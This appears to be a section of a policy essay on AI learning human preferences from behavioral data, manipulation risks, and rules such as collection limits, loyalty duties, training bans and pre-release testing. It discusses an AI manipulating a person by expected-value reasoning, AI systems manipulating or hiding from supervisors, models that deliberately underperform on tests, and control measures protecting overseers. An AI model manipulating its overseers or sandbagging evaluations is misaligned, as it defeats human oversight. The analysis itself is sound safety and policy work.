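Researchers have tried to learn people's biases and goals together, an approach that Rohin Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020). People's choices also change as they gain experience, which adds another difficulty. For example, someone's first month of restaurant choices in a new city may mostly reflect what they haven't tried yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modeling people's errors assumed that the way people choose stayed fixed.

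*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that inverse reinforcement learning turns facts about what people do into rules for what AI should do. Even a perfect account of how people treat strangers online wouldn't show that an AI ought to treat strangers the same way.

### What a long visit means

Companies that run feeds face a version of this problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

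In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse.

These numbers are invented but are consistent with the model. Each worthwhile video gives the user 2 units of value, videos watched only on impulse give none, and every video takes 1 unit of time.

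| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Videos watched on impulse | Length of visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Most tempting | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9, so the user quits |

The second and third feeds produce visits of the same length, but one is barely worth opening and the other is excellent. A company that kept making its feed more tempting would see visits grow from 11 videos to 19, and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare, so the mistake comes entirely from treating what people do as what they want. They suggest that even a little more evidence could help a company tell the two kinds of feed apart.

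### Asking people what they want to see

One way to get such evidence is to ask users what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they took the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, based on predictions of what the person would engage with, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

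| Tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm, compared with the newest tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| How much users wanted to see them, all tweets | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted to see them, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |

Twitter found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement algorithm. Yet users barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its selection of political tweets less. A system that learned people's political interests from their engagement would have inferred that they wanted more angry tweets than they said they did.

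The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers can therefore have faults too. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the problem. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the experiment can't show how such a feed would perform with a whole platform's content.

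### Users who adapt to the algorithm

Behavior becomes harder to interpret when people know that a company is learning from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but tends to keep listening to something livelier. To teach the music service what they want, they have to avoid music they would otherwise play.

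*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) mathematically analyzes how users change their behavior to influence an algorithm. In one example, a platform sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. A horror fan who clicks on the few comedies they enjoy will get a feed that is half comedy, so they skip those comedies. At first, the user gets better recommendations and the platform gets more clicks. But the platform's records now wrongly suggest that the user dislikes those comedies, which will mislead the platform if it uses the records to design a different algorithm.

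An experiment found that people do adapt in this way. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a music player. Some read that the algorithm mainly learned from likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly learned from how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much. In a survey afterward, nearly half of participants said they adapted their behavior on the platforms they normally used. Some browsed in private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods or ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

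A company can respond by recording something people control less, such as how long they pause on a post. Once users find out, they may start to control that too, and trust the company less. The 2023 paper proposes instead that platforms design "trustworthy" algorithms, which give users no reason to act strategically and guarantee them a minimum benefit. Its suggestions include offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

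A limit on data could have a similar effect if people trusted it. Someone who knows that one sad song won't shape their recommendations for months has less reason to skip it. A company with fewer records might then learn more from each one. Neither paper tested a legal limit, however.

### Knowledge that can help or exploit

To infer what people want from what they do, an AI has to know what mistakes they tend to make. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it has to learn a person's values and also their planner, the process that turns those values into actions. A description of the planner includes the person's weaknesses. An assistant that knows someone overspends when tired could hold a purchase until morning, but a shop's chatbot could use the same knowledge to send its best offer late at night.

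Safeguards against manipulation may also require knowledge of people's values. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides people's values when it puts them in situations where their own actions serve those values badly. Checking for this requires an estimate of those values. Without information about a person's aims, an AI couldn't tell whether an advertisement had informed or exploited that person. It might conclude from a manipulated purchase that the person loved the product.

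Even an AI designed to satisfy people's values could have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose it is 99% sure that a man wants the varied life he seems to want. It gives a 1% chance to a strange theory that winning a single video game would become what he truly valued if the AI persuaded him to live for it. Leaving him alone is worth 50 under either theory. Persuading him is worth 10,000 if the strange theory is right, because the game is so easy to win, and nothing if it is wrong. The expected value of persuading him is therefore 100, twice that of leaving him alone, so the AI persuades him.

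Better evidence about his values could reduce that 1%, which is a reason to let AI learn about people. But in the same model, even an AI that knew his values perfectly would gain by taking over any decision he makes badly. Its aims would also have to give weight to letting him decide for himself, which Armstrong and Mindermann concede their model doesn't yet capture.

### AI that knows little about people

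*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that safety researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all. Its main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system, which people review before anything is built. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the AI knows nothing about human judgment, but if the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may look good only because it suits the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exams, which raises the student's score but makes it a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

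Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. An AI whose goal accidentally has the wrong sign is more dangerous if the goal refers to human welfare than if it refers to solving puzzles. An AI can also manipulate its supervisors or hide its activity from them much more easily if it has a good psychological model of them. In their view, a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them.

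They acknowledge serious difficulties with their proposal. It is hard to tell an AI what to do without referring to what people want, and even an AI working on a transit system needs some model of its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. An AI that had mastered only theorem proving or manufacturing might be safe, but it isn't obvious how people would use it to make the future better.

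Other safety researchers have raised further objections. How much an AI needs to know about people may depend more on its task than on who trains it. People could give feedback to a physics AI without teaching it much about themselves, but an AI that sells things needs to understand customers however its developers train it. Keeping people out of training would also remove their feedback on how the AI reasons, which might be a valuable safeguard. And a sufficiently capable system could learn about people later, when it needed something from them, without having learned to care what they want.

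Garrabrant has since put more weight on a different reason, which is how easily people can supervise the system. People may be able to check whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but it is probably much harder to check whether an AI that is thinking about people intends to help or manipulate them.

Today's chatbots learn from text written by people, so they are far from what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. They would still learn from that text under a limit on behavioral data.

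### Panels, interviews and written principles

Developers can also learn about values from people who agree to take part. In Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people from 75 countries described their values and then talked with 21 language models, mostly about subjects of their own choosing. They rated the models' replies, explained what was good or bad about each conversation, and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. The researchers paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so participants' pay came to roughly

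1,500 × 70/60 × £9 = £15,750

That is about £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations, not counting the researchers' time or other costs.

| Source of evidence | Size | Main cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from a popular service | Up to hundreds of millions of people | Little extra, because the company collects them anyway | Real choices, but mixed with impulse, habit and strategy |
| Paid panel, as in PRISM | 1,500 people | About £15,750 in pay | Consent, explanations and known backgrounds, but only English speakers |
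| Interviews, as in the study by Park, Zou and colleagues | 1,052 people | About 2,100 hours of participants' time | Reasons and life histories, but also very detailed profiles |
| Public deliberation | Usually small groups | Organizers' and participants' time | People hear objections and can change their minds, but confident speakers may dominate |
| Written principles | From a few authors to a large public consultation | Time to draft and revise | Open to criticism, but often vague in hard cases |

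A panel can ask people why they prefer an answer, which a click doesn't reveal. It can also ask them a month later whether they regret following some advice. Companies that want to train for long-term satisfaction need this kind of evidence, and a panel could provide it without tracking every customer.

People's general statements about AI are an incomplete guide to what they will like. Most PRISM participants agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. But their general statements were only weakly related to how they judged the models after talking to them. They disagreed widely about whether it mattered that an AI reflected their values, giving this an average score of 54. The sample was also disproportionately white, Western and educated, so a developer that relied on it would hear too little from everyone else.

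Data from a panel can also be misused. PRISM links each rating to a detailed profile under a code number, and the researchers have published the data. A developer could use it to learn which answers please different kinds of people. The data would probably be less useful to a manipulator than the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues collected, because it records which answers people liked, not which ones changed their opinions.

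### How much alignment training depends on mass data

Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, doesn't seem to depend heavily on records of millions of people's behavior. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing feedback datasets often came from small or biased samples of online workers and people in the technology industry. Despite the datasets' many faults, developers had used this kind of feedback successfully.

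Developers also use customers' chats and ratings, but they publish little about how much each source contributes, so outsiders can't measure how much worse alignment would be without customers' data.

The Google Maps study was the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust knew of in August 2026. Learning values from mass behavior has therefore succeeded most clearly in choosing routes, where people mostly know what they are doing and a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. A strict limit on data collection would probably harm route recommendations more than the training that teaches chatbots to be honest.

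That could change as AI agents take over more decisions, such as booking travel or managing savings. Users will cancel some bookings and reverse some transfers, and these corrections could be much better evidence of what people want than clicks are. They would also show which bad decisions people fail to notice.

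## Limiting collection compared with limiting use, training and design

Collection limits would be hard to justify if another rule could prevent manipulation while letting companies keep the records that help them serve people and learn what those people want. Some proposed alternatives would control what a company does with its records. Others would control how it trains a model, what the model may do in a conversation, or when the company may release the model.

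### Duties of loyalty

A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches a duty of loyalty, even if the client loses nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a similar duty for companies that develop or operate AI agents, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare. A company would need informed consent to use data from an agent's work for anything beyond carrying out the user's instructions, including advertising and training. It would also have to disclose commissions, and it could not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.

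Loyalty requires more than being helpful. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission. Such a service could find a customer a good coat and still be disloyal if it left out a better one on which it earned no commission.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the duty to assistants and companions that people use for months. A company has a conflict of interest if it earns more when people keep talking and also decides how its chatbot responds. Lange considers this a breach even if no one is harmed, so a regulator would not have to prove harm or intent. The company would have to remove the conflict or keep it from affecting users, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behavior. If neither worked, it would have to stop the activity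 that creates the conflict.

The duty restricts a company's use of all four routes, because it concerns whose interests the company serves. But it is hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see an agent steering them, and that each user usually loses too little to make lawsuits effective. Lange proposes that companies record the reasons for decisions that affect users. An inspector could read those records, but a company can write down a respectable reason for a choice it made for profit. Disclosure is easier to check, but labeling the sponsored books in the e-book experiment did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

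It is also unclear whether the duty needs a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it does, because courts are unlikely to impose it on developers under existing law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that a chatbot's statements to users about itself and the trust it builds can create the duty.

Loyalty may even require companies to watch users more closely. Lange adds a duty of care, under which a company must look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice, such as growing dependence on an AI companion. He acknowledges that this gives the company more power over users. His proposal doesn't necessarily cover open models that people run on their own computers.

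### Bans on training for engagement or opinion change

Companion chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of the conversations in which users said they were leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A chatbot can learn such tactics if its developer rewards it for longer conversations. Banning that reward would restrict this way of learning from feedback, even when the data is anonymous, but it would not restrict the use of profiles, general models or live signals.

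According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2025 version of California's SB 243 contained a broader rule, requiring companies to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The committee's summary of the enacted law, in *SB 1119* (2026), does not include this requirement.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes a model bill that would ban training on what minors type and require consent for training on what adults type. The bill's definition of this "input data" doesn't require that the data identify anyone, so removing names would probably not avoid the rule. But a thumbs-up or a return visit may not count as information provided to a chatbot, so the rule may not cover them. The bill also limits whose data a company may use but not what it may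 train for, so a company with enough consenting adults could still train for engagement.

A ban on rewarding opinion change would prevent a company from copying the reward model that made open models more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The company could still tell a model to argue with facts, which increased persuasiveness about as much.

Inspectors could examine training code and reward data, but they would need access to both and would have to recognize substitutes for a banned reward. A company might claim to reward "satisfaction" and measure it by whether people open the app the next day. It could also train several versions without the banned reward and release the one that keeps people talking longest. A broad ban would affect useful products too, since a tutor that corrects a student's misconceptions is also changing opinions. Lawmakers could allow training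 on outcomes that someone other than the company measures, such as exam results.

### Bans on live persuasion loops

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, warns that AI could control people in a similar way to how a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. The system tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, changes its tactics and repeats the process until it reaches its target. In one of his examples, a person wearing AI glasses in a coffeehouse overhears a couple, generated by the glasses, praising their new car. When the person's eyes show interest in the engine, the couple talk more about performance.

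Rosenberg would ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimize their persuasive impact, which would restrict the use of live signals. He would also stop companies from keeping the behavioral data that AI-powered glasses need to work, and limit how companies use emotional data.

But any good conversation also involves this kind of loop, in which one person adjusts to the other's reactions. A doctor who sees that a patient is frightened, for example, explains the operation differently. A narrower rule, drawn from the thermostat analogy, would depend on who sets the target. Under that rule, a person could ask a chatbot to talk them out of smoking, but a cigarette company could not pay to have the chatbot talk them into it.

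An inspector could check whether pupil measurements reach the model that writes the couple's lines. Checking how a chatbot uses people's words is much harder, because the chatbot needs those words to answer. A company could also avoid writing down a target, because a chatbot trained on successful sales conversations might adapt its pitch to each customer without being told to.

### Whether datarails would work

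Skladany's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* proposes "datarails," a list of material that developers may not use in training. The list would cover neuroscience and behavioral economics, including research on how rewards, time pressure and the wording of a choice affect decisions. Datarails are meant to limit what AI learns about people in general.

Skladany's list includes anchoring, people's tendency to judge a number by comparison with one they saw earlier. Even if a developer removed every study of anchoring, the training text would still contain price tags that read "was $200, now $120," advice on haggling, and stories in which a seller starts high. A model could learn the effect from such text, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' program learned to steer people's choices without training on psychology texts. Skladany concedes that AI might discover human weaknesses from the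 way people communicate, but he doesn't think this excuses developers from acting.

Filtering would also be incomplete, because marketing blogs, self-help books and news articles repeat the same findings. If a collection of web pages contained a million passages about anchoring, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 10,000. Even without those passages, a chatbot with web search could look up the research during a conversation.

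A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text included the banned research, but Skladany cites no such experiment. Researchers would check whether each model could explain anchoring, predict how buyers respond to a high opening price, and get real buyers to pay more. If the filtered model failed only at explaining anchoring, datarails would have removed the vocabulary but not the ability to use the technique.

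Even if filtering worked, its effect might be small. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two strategies from research on persuasion were less persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade.

The knowledge is also useful to people who want to prevent manipulation. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes behavioral experiments that Britain's competition authority used to study how default settings shape people's choices on Apple and Google products. A model without such research would be less useful to that regulator, or to a shopper who asks whether a sales pitch is playing on their fears. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research and for isolated educational tools, but not for the shopper's ordinary chatbot.

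Skladany suggests checking compliance by having developers document their filtering and hand over random samples of training data, and by having governments or paid hackers try to extract banned knowledge from finished models. Samples could expose careless filtering. Extraction would be less reliable, because a model that describes anchoring may have learned it from price tags. It could then fail the test even if its developer had filtered the data properly. Developers would also have to retrain existing models, which he admits would take considerable resources.

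### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can measure how well a model manipulates people instead of restricting what goes into it. Google DeepMind (2026) presents an experiment by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues as a way to do this. In the experiment, people talked to a model that had a hidden goal. A test can detect the ability to manipulate however the model acquired it, but only under the conditions tested. For example, testing a model without memory doesn't show what it could do with a year of someone's conversations.

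Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses each new frontier model before its first public release. One threshold, which the company calls exploratory, is the ability to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. The company may release a model that reaches this threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It can consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

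OpenAI does less testing for manipulation. In April 2025 it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside its main safety framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written partly to meet the European code of practice, lists harmful manipulation as a risk. The document sets out levels of danger for the other three risks it covers but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its main framework because a model had accessed outside systems during cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

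Both companies are mainly concerned with other people misusing their models on a large scale, for instance to interfere in elections. These rules would mostly not cover an AI companion that makes money for its own developer by keeping lonely people talking.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring is reasonable, since some harms appear only after long use. Pi and colleagues criticize assessments at fixed times for the same reason. Tests can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are easy to exploit, and a chatbot raises the share of them who make a harmful decision from 20% to 60%. Across all users, the increase is only 0.8 percentage points. A test with 1,000 people would include about 20 members of the group, too few to study reliably. Monitoring could find the group, but only after the chatbot had harmed some of its members, and it would require records of their conversations.

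### What a collection limit adds

Rules about use leave the records in place. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives based on the model by Winters and colleagues, would stop companies from selling chat logs or choosing advertisements from them. Companies would need adults' consent to train on the logs, and the government would need a warrant to see them. But a company could keep each log for five years unless the user asked it to delete the log sooner. (The model bill would allow ten.)

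During those five years, a thief could copy the log, a court could order the company to hand it over, or Congress could change the law to permit a new use. An unrecorded conversation carries none of these risks. A limit on collection is also simpler to enforce, because an inspector who finds a forbidden database doesn't have to show that anyone meant to manipulate users or that a particular message manipulated them.

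A limit on new collection doesn't affect data that companies, criminals and governments already hold, unless lawmakers also require deletion. It doesn't bind foreign intelligence services, and it can't remove knowledge from models trained abroad or already downloaded.

### One companion chatbot and four manipulators

Suppose Marta approves changes to an AI system's safeguards at an AI company. Since her divorce, she has talked every evening to a companion chatbot from another company. It remembers their conversations and has saved the note "dreads weekends." Advertising pays for the service.

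The companion company earns more if she stays longer and buys what it advertises. A criminal wants her savings, and a foreign intelligence service wants access to her employer's systems. The AI system she oversees might pursue a goal of its own that requires her approval. The table assumes a strict collection limit, under which the companion company deletes each conversation when it ends and saves no notes.

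| Rule | Companion company | Criminal | Foreign intelligence service | AI system Marta oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection limit | Can't use the note, but can respond to what she types tonight | Has no log to steal | Can't buy or steal new logs, but may have older data | Can't obtain the note, but still sees her messages at work |
| Loyalty duty | May not use the note against her interests | Can still steal the note | Can't buy the note, but can steal it | Her employer has the duty, not the system |
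| Ban on training for engagement or opinion change | Can't reward the chatbot for keeping her online | Can use a model from elsewhere | Can train its own model | May be less likely to learn manipulation in training |
| Ban on live loops | Can't adjust a sponsor's pitch to her reactions | Ignores the ban | Ignores the ban | Her employer would have to detect the loop |
| Datarails | Its model may know fewer techniques | Can use an older model | Can train a model on the research | Starts with less knowledge, but may relearn it |
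| Testing before release | May reveal the problem if the test includes memory and lasts long enough | Affects only models from developers who test | Doesn't affect its own models | May reveal the ability, unless the system hides it |

Rules about use and design are most effective against the companion company, which has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. Such rules could stop the company from using Marta's note to advertise a weekend trip to her on a Friday night, while still letting the chatbot remember her daughter's name. A strict collection limit would prevent both the advertisement and the memory, but it would also do the most to protect her from the criminal and the intelligence service.

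An AI system is harder to restrain with any of these rules than the person who oversees it. OpenAI's framework describes models that can recognize a test when prompted and deliberately perform slightly worse when told to. A system that did this without being told to could pass a manipulation test.

### Protecting people in critical posts

Some AI safety researchers propose protecting the few people whose decisions matter most. A developer could at first let only designated staff talk to a new model, and give them no power to change its safeguards or copy its weights, so that persuading one of them would achieve less. Staff could work in pairs, since one might notice if the other was being manipulated. The new model could keep no long-term memory of either person, and a weaker model could rephrase messages in both directions, removing personal clues and perhaps some of the messages' persuasive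 force.

Keeping no memory of these employees is a very small collection limit. It avoids most of the drawbacks of a general limit because it doesn't affect products or customers. An employer can apply it without waiting for a law and can check its own systems for violations. In Marta's case, the limit would cover the system at work but not her companion chatbot, so her employer might also advise her to use a chatbot that stores nothing.

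These precautions also have drawbacks. Rephrasing could remove a detail that an overseer needs to spot a fault, and restricting who may talk to a model slows down testing. Some proposals would also screen staff regularly for psychological resilience, which would create a record of the weaknesses of a manipulator's main targets. It is hard to test how well these precautions would work against a very persuasive system. Researchers could replace the human overseer with a weaker model in tests, but the stronger model might then learn tricks that work only on other models.
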